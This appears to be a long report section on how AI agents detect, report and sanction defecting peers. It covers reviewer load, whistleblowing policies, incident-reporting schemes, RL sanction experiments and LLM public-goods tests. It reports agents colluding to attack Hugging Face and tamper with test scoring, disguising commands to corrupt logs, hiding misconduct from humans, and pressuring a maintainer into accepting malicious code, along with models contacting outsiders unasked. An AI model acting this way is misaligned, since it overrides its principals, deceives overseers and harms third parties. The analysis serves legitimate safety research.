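Humans respond more slowly than agents, but the delay does little lasting harm as long as the defecting agent can make up the loss and is still there to do so. Suppose A skips its contribution every hour and the responsible person takes eight hours to reply. B, C and D lose 192 minutes between them, whereas a mistaken 15-minute penalty would take only 20 minutes from the group. But the log records all eight missed contributions, so the reviewer can tell A to make up the 160 minutes, which would give B, C and D back their 64 minutes each.

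An incident in July 2026 shows how slow people can be to notice misbehaviour when they are not watching. OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone on a difficult cybersecurity problem. About 1,200 of them found one another on a message board that one agent had created, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, another AI company. They wanted to tamper with the test's automated scoring so that it would not detect their cheating. OpenAI took a week to realise what its agents were doing, according to *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (Kahn, 2026). Anderson notes that OpenAI had deliberately disabled its monitoring for these tests, so a company with working monitors would probably have noticed sooner.

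Outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research also had far more logs than they could read in their six days at OpenAI's offices, so they had to rely on AI models to analyse them. Kahn writes that Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, said these analyses often missed key details or were simply wrong. Even when people give their full attention, there may be too few of them to judge what a large group of agents has done.

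### When false alarms overload the reviewer

A much smaller group can also overload a reviewer. Suppose one person is responsible for 50 agents that each work 40 hours a week, or 2,000 hours in total. As before, agents defect 100 times in those hours, and B's detector raises 185 alarms, 95 of them false. At 10 minutes per report, the reviewer needs about 31 hours a week to check them all. The groups lose only 20 hours a week to the 100 defections, so reviewing every alarm takes more time than the defections do.

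Agents can reduce the load by asking the accused agent for an explanation before they report it. As before, suppose an innocent agent can back up its explanation nine times in ten and a defector can do so one time in ten. The agents can also run a second, independent check.

| What agents report | Reports a week | Share that are correct | Defections reported, out of 100 | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
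| Every alarm | 185 | 49% | 90 | 31 |
| Alarms with no explanation that checks out | 91 | 90% | 81 | 15 |
| The same, confirmed by a second check | 73 | 99% | 73 | 12 |

With both filters, the reviewer saves 19 hours a week and misses 17 more defections. That is a good trade when the defection is skipped maintenance, but a bad one when it is deleting files, because one missed deletion may matter more than 100 false alarms.

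Duplicate reports can undo the saving. If B, C and D each report every alarm, the reviewer receives 555 reports and would need 93 hours to check them. The agents therefore need a single case file here too. A reviewer with that many reports might start approving them unread. The agents would then in effect be deciding the penalties, even though a person signed each one, and about half of the penalties would be false.

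### Can others exploit an agent that only reports?

If nobody acts on B's reports, A can defect as freely as if B had absorbed the loss. But if people do act on them, B's refusal to punish gives A no advantage. Suppose a reviewer reads every alarm, always judges correctly and penalises only real defectors. A is then penalised for 90% of its defections, and just over 13 minutes per penalty is enough to deter it. That is slightly less than the 14 minutes needed when the agents punish on every alarm, because an honest agent no longer risks being punished for a false alarm.

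The result depends heavily on what share of the reports the reviewer reads. If the reviewer has time for only one in four, the penalty has to exceed 53 minutes. How quickly the reviewer decides matters much less, as long as A or its principal will still be there to bear the penalty.

The objection is stronger in open environments, where a report may reach nobody with power over A. Even there, B can protect itself without punishing anyone. It can stop doing A favours, or ask A to do its share first. These steps use only resources that belong to B's principal. In the test-suite group, though, withholding contributions would also hurt C and D, so B should do this only with its principal's approval and after telling C and D.

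### Limited sanctions that people authorise in advance

Between punishing freely and only reporting, there is a middle position in which people agree on small sanctions beforehand and let agents apply them. The Japanese villages did something similar when they let their detectives demand sake from occasional offenders. The four principals in the test-suite group could adopt these terms:

- Any agent may ask another about a breach and post a notice in the log.
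- If the accused has no explanation that checks out and an independent check confirms the breach, it must make up the 20 minutes and pay a fine of 5 minutes.
- The fine is the same however many agents report the breach.
- Only people may suspend an agent or penalise one that says it is following orders.
- Every penalty goes into the log, and an agent can appeal to a person.

A loses 12 minutes making up its contribution, which brings the total penalty to 17 minutes. The group catches 73% of defections under these terms, so A loses an average of 12.4 minutes per defection, slightly more than the 12 it gains. A compliant agent will receive a mistaken penalty only about once in 4,000 hours, or 100 working weeks. The person responsible for 50 agents could review one in ten of the 73 weekly cases, which would take a little over an hour.

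These terms largely address the four premises. A's principal has accepted the penalty, B's principal has agreed to the work of enforcing it, and both know how much they can lose. If a person finds that the group made a mistake, the other agents can repay A in minutes.

Errors that repeat across copies remain the main danger, because the figure of one mistaken penalty in 4,000 hours assumes that the checks are independent. The group can add an automatic stop that suspends all penalties when alarms go off for all four agents in the same hour. Independent alarms would coincide like this only about once in 13,700 hours, so a broken detector is a more likely explanation, and penalties should stay suspended until a person has looked at it.

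Agents may also overstep their authority. B could describe a serious dispute as a series of small breaches to keep the decision for itself, so a person should check some of the cases that agents settle. Terms like these are fair only if A's principal has accepted them. In an open environment, B cannot write the terms alone and then treat A as bound by them.

### Whom should the agent tell?

B could report a breach to four kinds of recipient.

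| Recipient | What the recipient can do | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| B's own principal | Tell B what to do next, or contact A's principal | Has no power over A |
| A's principal | Change A's instructions and repay the loss | May have ordered the breach |
| The operator of the repository | Check server records and limit A's access | May not know what the principals agreed |
| An outside body | Compare cases from many groups and warn others | Usually cannot see the logs |

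B should normally report to its own principal first, because B works for that person and the report may contain their private data. With that person's permission, B can then send the same evidence to A's principal, who is often best placed to correct an error in A's instructions.

It may be wrong to tell the principal first if the principal is involved in the misconduct. *AIs as Whistleblowers* proposes that before telling a user about possible misconduct, an assistant should consider whether the user is the source of it, might accidentally alert the wrongdoer, or is the only one with crucial context. In one example, an assistant monitoring a company's use of AI finds that someone has changed a safety test to skip three cases and described this as removing unreliable tests. That could be routine maintenance or a way of hiding bad results, and someone who works on the tests is more likely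 to know which.

### Models that contacted outsiders unasked

In 2025, Anthropic described tests in which its Claude 4 models sometimes contacted outsiders. Dubach recounts in *Your AI Assistant Might Rat You Out* that the dispute began with a tweet by Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman, which outraged many people. Bowman wrote that if Claude Opus 4 thought a user was doing something immoral, it might contact the press or regulators, or try to lock the user out of computer systems.

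Dubach thinks most critics misunderstood the conditions under which the model might report wrongdoing. According to Willison, in *t3dotgg/SnitchBench*, it might do so if a user showed it evidence of wrongdoing and told it to "take initiative" in enforcing its moral values. Theo Browne then built a benchmark, SnitchBench, that tried the same thing on other models. Dubach notes that nearly all the models in Willison's own experiment were willing to report the fraud.

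Given the conditions, these results do not show that a model would contact the police during ordinary work. That is only partly reassuring, because many agents can send email, and a developer might tell an agent to take initiative without meaning that it should call a regulator.

A serious argument for letting agents report to outsiders is that an agent may be the only witness to a crime, and reporting to its principal is useless if the principal is the criminal. But an agent often sees only part of the evidence, a false accusation can ruin someone, and a model that runs in thousands of companies could make the same false accusation in many of them. These risks clearly outweigh the benefit of reporting a missed maintenance hour to outsiders, but the choice is much harder when a crime endangers lives.

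Developers have mostly chosen caution. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks Claude to report rogue behaviour, its own or another AI's, to the people it answers to, even if they haven't asked. But it asks Claude to basically rule out unauthorised whistleblowing to outsiders for now. Anthropic says this is because Claude's judgement is not yet good enough, mistakes could do great harm, and society has not set up support for such reports. It concedes that an exemplary human professional might sometimes act differently.

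The 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, forbade models to adopt the goal of enforcing laws or morality, and named whistleblowing and vigilantism as examples. An agent would probably violate that rule by punishing a peer on its own initiative, but probably not by applying a penalty its principal had authorised, because it would then be following instructions.

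### Hotlines for agents

Two outside hotlines opened in September 2026 after a series of incidents with AI agents, according to Euronews' *Got a rogue AI?* (2026). AI agents can use them to report suspected misbehaviour by other agents.

A hotline could be useful when A's principal ignores a complaint, or when an agent sees a problem that affects many groups. But under Anthropic's rule Claude would need permission to use it, so principals who want their agents to report serious cases should say so in advance and specify which data the agents may share.

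Outsiders also have trouble judging what agents send them. In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, Schneier, a well-known security expert, reproduces two unsolicited emails that he calls "vaguely coherent". The sender of one described itself as an autonomous Claude instance with its own server, $4.75 in a digital wallet and 24 hours to turn that into $10. Schneier suspects that agents write to him because their training data suggest he is someone to contact about security problems. A hotline has to work out whether such a message is a real warning, a confused one or a hoax. It also faces the same problem as the reviewer of 50 agents, with more senders and less access to their logs.

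### Do agents report one another?

A reporting channel is useful only if agents use it, and the 2026 incidents suggest they may not. Of the roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, only a handful considered alerting OpenAI and none did, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). Some recognised that hacking another company was outside their task, but continued because their peers were doing it. Agents sometimes asked one another what was allowed, but did not ask a human.

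One possible explanation, according to Anderson, is that most of the agents who saw the misconduct had a reason to hide it, because an agent was unlikely to discover the message board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. OpenAI also believes that training agents to work under the direction of other agents made them more willing to defer to the group. Anderson thinks similar reasoning applies to tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 coordinated through public code repositories and tried to pressure a software maintainer into accepting malicious code.

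Accomplices in any group tend to stay silent, so their silence is weak evidence about what C would do if it saw A defect. Under better conditions, Claude models usually did report problems, as in the experiments by Vaid and by Ozer and colleagues, and some of Anthropic's agents called in a human as part of a truce. So it seems that some models will report to a human they work for, at least when they are not already involved. Developers should still give the job of reporting misconduct to an agent outside the group rather than rely on members to report their own.

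### What a useful report contains

A reviewer who wasn't there needs evidence as well as an accusation. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) argue in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that existing incident reports are insufficient because they rely mostly on public data and so leave out useful but sensitive information, such as an agent's written reasoning and browser history.

Public registries record less but can still be a useful model. Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* gives each disclosed incident a permanent number and a source with a supporting quotation. It records what the agent did, how it came to do it, what it had access to, whether a safeguard held and whether anyone was harmed.

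In 2026, a coalition of more than 120 organisations, including Nvidia and Cisco, proposed a more demanding scheme called the Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* explains that the companies themselves would report serious security incidents and certain near misses. They would have to keep the prompts, the record of the agents' actions, and the identities and permissions involved. They would warn affected organisations as soon as possible and send SAFE a confidential report within four business days. A public account would follow within 30 days where appropriate, and an update on repairs within 90 days.

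The draft would require a company to report an incident whether or not the agent meant harm. This rule would also be sensible for B, which knows that A's 20 minutes are missing but often doesn't know why. B should therefore report the incident as a breach and let the reviewer decide whether it was a defection. The draft doesn't legally protect companies that disclose something damaging, which may discourage some from reporting. A principal might similarly hesitate to pass on a report that exposes its own agent's mistakes.

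For a breach in the test-suite group, B's report should include:

- the rule, and where A's principal accepted it
- the log entries, with times, and a copy that neither A nor B can change
- how B detected the breach, and how often that method is wrong
- A's explanation, and what B found when it checked it
- what each agent has lost, and whether the loss is continuing
- which models B and any supporting witnesses run on, and whether B would gain from a penalty
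- the decision B needs, and by when.

The protected copy matters because agents can tamper with the evidence. According to Axios, the agents that attacked Hugging Face learned to run one command while appearing to run another, which altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts investigators examined. OpenAI also failed to keep about 10% of the logs, according to Kahn.

### What may the agent do while it waits?

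An agent that sees another defect can keep contributing, save the evidence, back up its own work and check the defector's code before relying on it. It can also stop doing optional favours for the defector. If the defector is causing irreparable damage, the agent can use any emergency hold the principals have authorised, such as blocking deletions for an hour, and tell a person at once.

If nobody replies to B's report, B should not treat the silence as permission to punish. The report can name a second person to contact if the first doesn't answer, and B's principal can decide beforehand what B should do if neither answers. For example, the principal might allow B to lose up to 16 minutes a week, as before. If a third missed contribution would take the loss to 24 minutes, B could tell C and D when and why it will stop contributing, and then stop until someone replies.

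## What do reinforcement-learning agents learn about enforcing norms?

Principals can tell their agents in writing which sanctions to use and when, or a developer can let agents learn this by trial and error. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a number called a reward after them, and gradually comes to favor the actions that bring more reward. In the main experiments on sanctions among such agents, which date from 2017 to 2022, the agents control figures in simple video games. Nobody tells these agents why a norm matters, so they enforce it only if their rewards lead them to.

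### Why independent learners use up a shared resource

DeepMind's *Understanding Agent Cooperation* introduced the sequential social dilemma, in which an agent cooperates through its behavior over hundreds of small steps, rather than by choosing how much to contribute, as in a public goods game. The agent therefore has to learn how to cooperate as well as whether to.

*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) sets a common-pool dilemma in a simulated orchard. At each step, an apple regrows in an empty spot with probability 5% if three or four apples are nearby, 1% if one or two are, and 0% if none are. An agent that takes one of three apples gets it at once, but raises the average wait for a new one nearby from 20 steps to 100. A single agent with its own orchard learned to harvest sustainably because it bore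 the whole loss. In a group, most of the loss falls on others, and an agent that holds back mainly leaves more apples for its rivals. The loss also comes long after the act that caused it, while other agents keep changing their behaviour, so a learner can hardly connect the loss to the act.

### Removing rivals is not enforcement

Each of Perolat's agents could also fire a beam that removed another agent from the game for 25 steps. Firing took some time but no points. The groups went through three phases:

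- For about 900 episodes of 1,000 steps each, the agents were poor harvesters and apples stayed plentiful. They found no use for the beam and stopped firing it.
- They then became so good at harvesting that they stripped the orchard early in every episode. At the worst point they collected less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random.
- From about episode 1,500, they learned to remove rivals when apples were scarce, and later when apples were more plentiful too. The harvest recovered to slightly above its original level.

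The agents used the beam to remove rivals and get more apples, and the orchard recovered because fewer agents were picking at any one time. The beam was not a sanction, because no norm existed. A developer who looked only at the harvest might still conclude that the agents had learned to punish overharvesting.

After 3,000 episodes, an agent did better with the beam than without it, whatever the others did. The group, however, did best when seven agents never fired. When only one agent in twelve had a beam, it guarded a territory, harvested it sustainably and collected more than the others, who mostly depleted the rest of the map. Incomes became more unequal where walls made territories easy to guard. Excluding others can therefore protect a resource, but it can also give most of that resource to the agent that first learns to do it.

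### A reward for fairness

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, changed what the agents wanted. They adapted a formula that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt had devised to explain human behaviour. In a group of *N* agents, an agent *i* with *r*<sub>i</sub> points receives the reward

*U*<sub>i</sub> = *r*<sub>i</sub> − *α*/(*N* − 1) × Σ max(*r*<sub>j</sub> − *r*<sub>i</sub>, 0) − *β*/(*N* − 1) × Σ max(*r*<sub>i</sub> − *r*<sub>j</sub>, 0).

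The sums run over all the other agents *j*. The first adds up how far others are ahead of *i*, and *α* sets how much *i* minds being behind, as a crude model of envy. The second adds up how far *i* is ahead of others, and *β* sets how much *i* minds being ahead, as a model of guilt. Agents in a video game earn points at different moments, so Hughes and colleagues replaced each agent's points in the two sums with a running total in which older points count for less.

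Their groups had five agents, and the best results came with *α* = 5 and *β* = 0.05. An agent could fine another, which took 1 point from itself and 50 from the target. Suppose an agent with *α* = 5 and *β* = 0 has 10 points, as do three others, and a defector has 30. The basic formula, without running totals, gives these rewards:

| | Before the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|
| Punisher's points | 10 | 9 |
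| Defector's points | 30 | −20 |
| Each other agent's points | 10 | 10 |
| Total by which others are ahead of the punisher | 20 | 3 |
| Punisher's reward | 10 − 1.25 × 20 = −15 | 9 − 1.25 × 3 = 5.25 |

The fine raises the punisher's reward by 20.25, even though the punisher loses one point. A selfish agent, with *α* = 0, would lose 1 and gain nothing unless the defector later changed its behaviour. In this group, a fine immediately increases the punisher's reward if the defector's lead is greater than 3 + 4/*α*, so a lead of four points is enough when *α* = 5.

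Whether a fine is worthwhile depends heavily on how little the punisher spends compared with what the target loses. In the test-suite group, A has 44 minutes after it defects and the others have 24 each. If B alone spends 5 minutes to take 15 from A, A's lead over B shrinks from 20 minutes to 10, but C and D each move 5 minutes ahead of B. The leads over B still total 20 minutes, so B is no less envious, and it has lost 5 minutes. No value of *α* would make this penalty worthwhile for B within the hour. If B, C and D split the 5 minutes equally, A's lead over each falls to 6.7 minutes and the three stay level, so the penalty is worthwhile for each of them if *α* is above 0.375. More generally, when all the agents except the target start level, a lone punisher becomes less envious only if the target loses more than *N* − 1 times what the punisher spends.

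Hughes and colleagues tested envy and guilt in two games. Harvest is an orchard much like Perolat's. In Cleanup, apples grow only if someone leaves the orchard to clear waste from the water supply, which earns the cleaner nothing. Envy worked better in Harvest, where one envious agent in a group of five could keep the apples growing by fining those who overharvested, though the fines consumed a huge part of what the group collected. Guilt worked better in Cleanup, where two of the five agents regularly cleaned and nobody had to punish anyone. But guilt worked only if most of the group felt it, because agents who didn't could exploit those who did.

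Envy didn't help in Cleanup, probably because a fine can discourage an agent from picking apples without leading it to discover cleaning. Like Cleanup, the test-suite norm requires agents to contribute, not just hold back, so whoever penalizes A should also tell A what it has to do.

A more serious problem is that an envious agent reacts to income rather than to breaches. If A came out 20 minutes ahead in an hour because it had found a faster way to do its own work, an envious B would have the same reason to fine it as if it had broken the norm, and the fine would be a false sanction. If A deleted a shared file without gaining anything, envy would give B no reason to act.

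### Learned tit for tat and learned payments

An agent can also respond to a defection by changing how it plays. In *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (2017), Lerer and Peysakhovich extended tit for tat to games in which no single move counts as a defection. Before the game, each agent learns a cooperative way of playing, which maximises the players' joint score, and a selfish one. During the game, it keeps a running estimate of how much its partner has gained by departing from cooperative play, called the partner's debit.

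Once the debit passes a threshold, the agent plays selfishly for just long enough to cancel the partner's gain, then cooperates again. If a partner has gained 6 points and loses half a point per step while cooperation is suspended, the agent retaliates for slightly more than 12 steps. The threshold prevents small errors in the estimates from setting off a retaliation spiral.

Lerer and Peysakhovich tried this in a coin-collecting game and in a version of Pong where scoring takes more from the opponent than it gives the scorer. The agents cooperated with each other and did not let a selfish partner exploit them for long. But the method, like withdrawing cooperation in general, works better in pairs than in groups. An agent also needs a good simulation of the game to learn both ways of playing in advance.

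In *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2020) let agents reward one another instead of punishing. In their two-player Escape Room game, one agent must lose a point by pulling a lever before the other can leave through a door and earn 10. If the second agent gave the first 2 points, both would be better off. Yet agents with an ordinary "give reward" action learned to use it only sometimes. Giving a reward works by changing what the recipient learns, which shows up only in later episodes, while an ordinary learner adjusts its actions to the rewards of the current episode.

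Yang and colleagues therefore had each agent learn a separate rule for rewarding other agents. The agents play an episode with these rewards, the recipients learn from it, and the agents play again. Each giver then adjusts its rule based on its score in the second episode minus the rewards it gave away in the first. With this method, agents came close to the best possible joint score in the Escape Room. In a two-player version of Cleanup, one agent cleaned while the other picked apples and rewarded the cleaner.

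*D3C* (2020) challenges the Cleanup result. Apples grew quickly and agents always faced the same way in Yang's version of the game, which made it easier, and an ordinary learning algorithm also did very well in it. *D3C* also notes that Yang's method requires each agent to have access to the others' policies and rewards. Yang and colleagues built a variant of the method in which agents estimate one another's policies, but agents still need one another's observations and rewards, which competing principals are unlikely to share.

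An agent can also use payments to exploit others. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, an agent that could pay its partner played against an ordinary learner that could not. The paying agent learned to defect while paying the other to cooperate, and their combined payoff was lower than if both had cooperated.

Sanctions probably pose the same learning problem as payments. B spends time penalizing A now, and the benefit comes only if A behaves differently later. An agent that learns only from the current episode will see the lost time but not the benefit, so it will stop punishing.

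### Learning the norm from what the group punishes

In the designs so far, agents judge others by income or by a cooperative policy learned beforehand. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021), agents instead work out the norm from who was punished for what. In one of the paper's two games, 16 agents plant and eat berries of three colours. Each colour grows faster the more of the field it covers, so the group does best by planting only one colour. Half the agents prefer red berries, half prefer green, and none prefer blue.

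In Vinitsky and colleagues' experiments, agents can zap one another with a beam. The first hit freezes the target for 25 steps, and a second soon afterwards takes 10 points from the target and removes it for another 25 steps. Every agent receives a record of all the zaps and of the occasions when someone could have zapped but didn't. In the Classifier Norm Model, each agent uses this record to train a classifier, a small neural network that predicts whether the group would punish an agent in a given scene. The agent gets a bonus for zapping when the classifier predicts disapproval and a penalty twice as large for zapping when it doesn't.

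Groups with the classifier settled on one colour more often and earned more than groups of ordinary learners. Both kinds of group zapped about equally often in this game, so the gain came from whom the classifier groups zapped. To show that a norm had formed, Vinitsky and colleagues measured how much more likely an agent was to be zapped if it was free-riding or planting another colour. The same comparison would have shown whether Perolat's agents were punishing overharvesters.

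Some groups settled on blue. If a few agents happened to plant blue and zap free-riders early on, the classifiers learned to label planting blue as approved, and the bonus then rewarded every agent for enforcing that norm. This fits Boyd and Richerson's proof that punishment can stabilise almost any rule.

Vinitsky and colleagues also had to stop the classifiers from learning after 50 million steps, because otherwise earnings in the second game, a version of Cleanup, rose sharply and then fell. One possible reason is that once agents stop breaking a norm, the classifiers get no new examples of violations and lose the ability to recognise them. Another is that agents were still zapping some cooperators by accident, and the classifiers learned from this to label cooperation as deserving punishment. Groups whose classifiers were trained only on the zaps each agent saw for itself did better than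 ordinary learners, but worse than groups with the full public record.

### Practising on pointless rules

If agents forget how to enforce a norm when breaches are rare, it might help to give them more rules to enforce. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), using groups of eight agents that ate 24 kinds of berry. One kind was poisonous. A hundred steps after an agent ate it, every further berry gave that agent 1 point instead of 4. Without a rule, agents never learned to avoid the poison, because its effect came too late for them to connect it with the berry.

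In a second version of the game, an agent that ate the poisonous berry was marked by a change of colour visible to the other agents. Hitting any agent with a punishing beam took 20 points from the punisher and 35 from the target. If the target was marked, the punisher also received 35 points, for a net gain of 15. In a third version, agents were also marked for eating one particular harmless berry. The researchers call the ban on this berry a silly rule.

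The silly rule led to more violations and more punishment at first. But agents with this rule learned to avoid both forbidden berries faster and more thoroughly than agents with only the useful rule learned to avoid their one forbidden berry. They were poisoned less throughout training. Their groups earned more in the middle of training but not at the end, when the points lost in enforcing a useless rule may have offset the benefit. Some groups with only the useful rule relapsed into punishing unmarked agents, but no group with the silly rule did.

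A second rule probably helps because it gives agents more practice at spotting and hitting marked agents, which takes the same skills under either rule. The later version, *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, draws the same conclusion about apparently pointless rules. But this is weak support for adding silly rules to the test-suite group, whose agents don't have to learn to aim a beam. A silly rule, such as requiring a status report that nobody reads, would also take time from every principal.

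The 35-point reward is also a bounty, which removes second-order free-riding by making enforcement profitable. An agent gains on average by firing whenever the chance that its target is marked exceeds 20/35, or about 57%. But each shot loses the group 20 points if the target is marked and 55 if it isn't. A bounty can therefore reward agents for punishing on evidence that is too weak for the group's good. Such an agent would also gain from inducing others to break the rule, if it could.

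### What newer work has added

Later work has begun to separate learning a norm from enforcing it. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024), agents consider possible rules and infer from others' behaviour which ones the group follows. Without any sanctions, they learn norms quickly from experienced agents and pass them on as members come and go. This suggests that agents do not need punishment to find out what a norm requires. The experiments do not address why a selfish agent would comply.

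*Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (2026) criticises earlier designs that only add a punishing action, rely on reputation systems, or assume that punishers benefit. It aims instead for agents to learn when to punish. *The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas* (2026) develops a theory in which norms are shared signals that each agent does best to follow if the others do, and presents the experiments by Köster and Vinitsky as the kind of evidence such a theory should connect with.

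Some recent designs still have the environment impose the penalty. In *LMFPPO-UBP*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) observe that most frameworks rely on punishment rules set from outside, and their own rule is also set from outside. They simulate 40,000 agents on a grid, where each takes part in five overlapping public goods games with its neighbours. Contributing to all five takes 5 points from an agent and returns *r* points to it, where *r* is the factor by which the game multiplies contributions. A defector automatically loses half a point for each of its four neighbours that cooperates, and the cooperators lose no points by punishing. With four cooperating neighbours, contributing therefore earns more than defecting once *r* is above 3, compared with 5 without the penalty. They report fast and stable cooperation, as one would expect once the penalty has changed which action earns more.

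### What carries over to deployed agents?

The biggest difference from deployed agents is the price of enforcement, which was usually very low or zero.

| Design | What the enforcer gives up | What the target loses | What counts as a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perolat and colleagues | A little time | 25 steps | Nothing: there is no norm |
| Hughes and colleagues | 1 point | 50 points | Nothing fixed: agents react to income gaps |
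| Lerer and Peysakhovich | Gains from cooperation, for a time | Slightly more than it gained | Departing from a learned cooperative policy |
| Vinitsky and colleagues | A little time | 25 steps, then 10 points and 25 more steps | Whatever the group tends to punish |
| Köster and colleagues | Nothing: it gains 15 points | 35 points | Eating a berry on the designers' list |
| *LMFPPO-UBP* | Nothing | Half a point per cooperating neighbour | Not contributing |

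We therefore can't conclude from these results that agents would learn to enforce a norm when doing so requires a sacrifice like the one in the test-suite group. The researchers also fixed the norm in several designs, and Köster's game marked violators without error. Deployed agents, by contrast, have to deal with doubtful evidence, conflicting orders and disputes about what the norm means.

Deployed agents also have far less time to learn. Vinitsky's classifiers learned for 50 million steps, which would take about 5,700 years if each step were an hour of work. Perolat's agents depleted their orchard in hundreds of episodes before they recovered, and real principals would not accept such losses. A developer would have to train agents in simulation, and what they learn might not work outside it.

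Agents built on language models can start from what they already know and follow written instructions. Ye and Steinhardt gave theirs a goal in words and told them to improve from feedback over a few rounds. Punishment may also not need to be as prompt for such agents. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the envy signal, it stopped helping, because punishment no longer coincided with overharvesting. An agent that can read "this penalty is for Monday's missing 20 minutes" can connect the penalty to the offense even if a reviewer takes a day to decide. But language-model agents' willingness to punish may be very different from that of reinforcement-learning agents. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), language-model agents that deliberated about their group's rules never proposed costly punishment by peers in 30 runs.

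The effects of different rewards are more likely to carry over to language-model agents, at least if developers use reinforcement learning to train them for shared work. A reward for equal outcomes can lead an agent to punish others for doing well, a bounty for punishing can lead it to act on weak evidence, and a reward for agreeing with the group can lead it to enforce a norm that nobody wants. A safer reward would depend on whether an independent check confirmed the breach, and would subtract the losses the penalty caused to everyone, including the target.

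The problem of rare breaches probably carries over too. Yang's payer also became worse at telling successful cleaning from failed attempts once its partner rarely failed. An agent that stops learning at deployment won't forget in this way, but one that a developer keeps training on logs from a well-behaved group might. The planted breaches used to test B's detector would also supply the examples those logs lack.

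## How do language-model agents treat a defector?

A language model that joins a group like the test-suite agents hasn't practised in that group, but it has habits from its training. Researchers have begun to measure those habits by testing models in experiments that economists designed for people.

### Groups that mostly reward

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adapted Gürerk's experiment, in which players choose between a group with sanctions and one without. Seven agents running on the same model played 15 rounds. In each round an agent picked a group, decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute, and received an equal share of 1.6 times its group's contributions. In the group with sanctions, an agent could spend one token to either give another member 1 token or take 3 away. The agents couldn't talk, their names changed every round, and the prompt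 gave them no goal.

Free-riding here means contributing 5 tokens or fewer. The last five rows show reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

| Players | Average contribution, out of 20 | Chose the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward | Free-riding choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Gürerk's experiment) | 18.3 | 93% at the end | 1.66 | Near 0% at the end |
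| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0.50 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort (one run) | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% | 0.22 | 7% |
| o1-preview (one run) | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 | 69% |

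Llama's agents contributed as much as people did, but they relied on rewards, while people relied on punishment. Agents that give many rewards can have a low ratio of punishment to reward and still use some punishment. Without any punishment, an agent earns 40 tokens plus 0.6 for each token contributed, so Llama's agents should have averaged 51.2, but they earned 46.8. Each token spent on punishment reduces total earnings by 4, so each agent probably spent about one per round. GPT-4o's agents earned almost exactly what they would have earned without punishment.

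Rewards work well in this game because the recipient gains every token the giver spends. But a group has to keep giving rewards every round, whereas a credible threat of punishment takes no tokens from anyone while everyone complies. With seven members, contributing 20 tokens leaves an agent 15.4 tokens worse off, so a purely selfish agent would need 15.4 tokens in rewards each round to contribute.

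The reasoning models did much worse. o1-mini explained one choice by writing that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff". Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues suggest that better reasoning may lead models to make choices that are rational for one agent but bad for the group.

These models are now old, and newer results don't support that as a general rule. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models on 38 games. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated about 39–40% of the time with or without extended reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time without it and 26.5% with it. Cooperation rates varied far more by developer than by reasoning, from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

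### When punishment lowers contributions

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) used the same payoffs as the test-suite example, with groups of four agents playing ten rounds. The agents ran on six sizes of Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. In one condition, they could spend 1 token to take 3 away from another agent.

The last column shows how the punishment an agent received changed with each extra token it contributed. A positive number means agents that contributed more received more punishment.

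| Players | Last-round contribution, no punishment | With punishment | Change | Extra punishment per token contributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.0 | 15.2 | +12.2 | – |
| Qwen 0.5B | 9.78 | 9.53 | −0.25 | 0.07 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 12.99 | 10.79 | −2.20 | 0.62 |
| Qwen 3B | 11.45 | 9.12 | −2.32 | −0.01 |
| Qwen 7B | 15.56 | 13.59 | −1.97 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 14B | 12.47 | 10.29 | −2.18 | 0.41 |
| Qwen 32B | 8.01 | 7.50 | −0.51 | −0.25 |

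Without punishment, people's contributions collapse, but Qwen's stayed flat or rose over the ten rounds, so there was less decline for punishment to correct among the models. Still, every group could have contributed more, and punishment didn't raise contributions in any of them.

Three of the six model sizes punished high contributors more than low ones. Among people, revenge explains some of this antisocial punishment, but among the models Teo found almost no link between being punished in one round and punishing in the next. The 1.5B and 14B models showed the pattern in the first round, before any agent had a reason for revenge. The largest model punished low contributors more. Teo warns that which contributors were punished more changed with model size and prompt wording, so the result needs replication.

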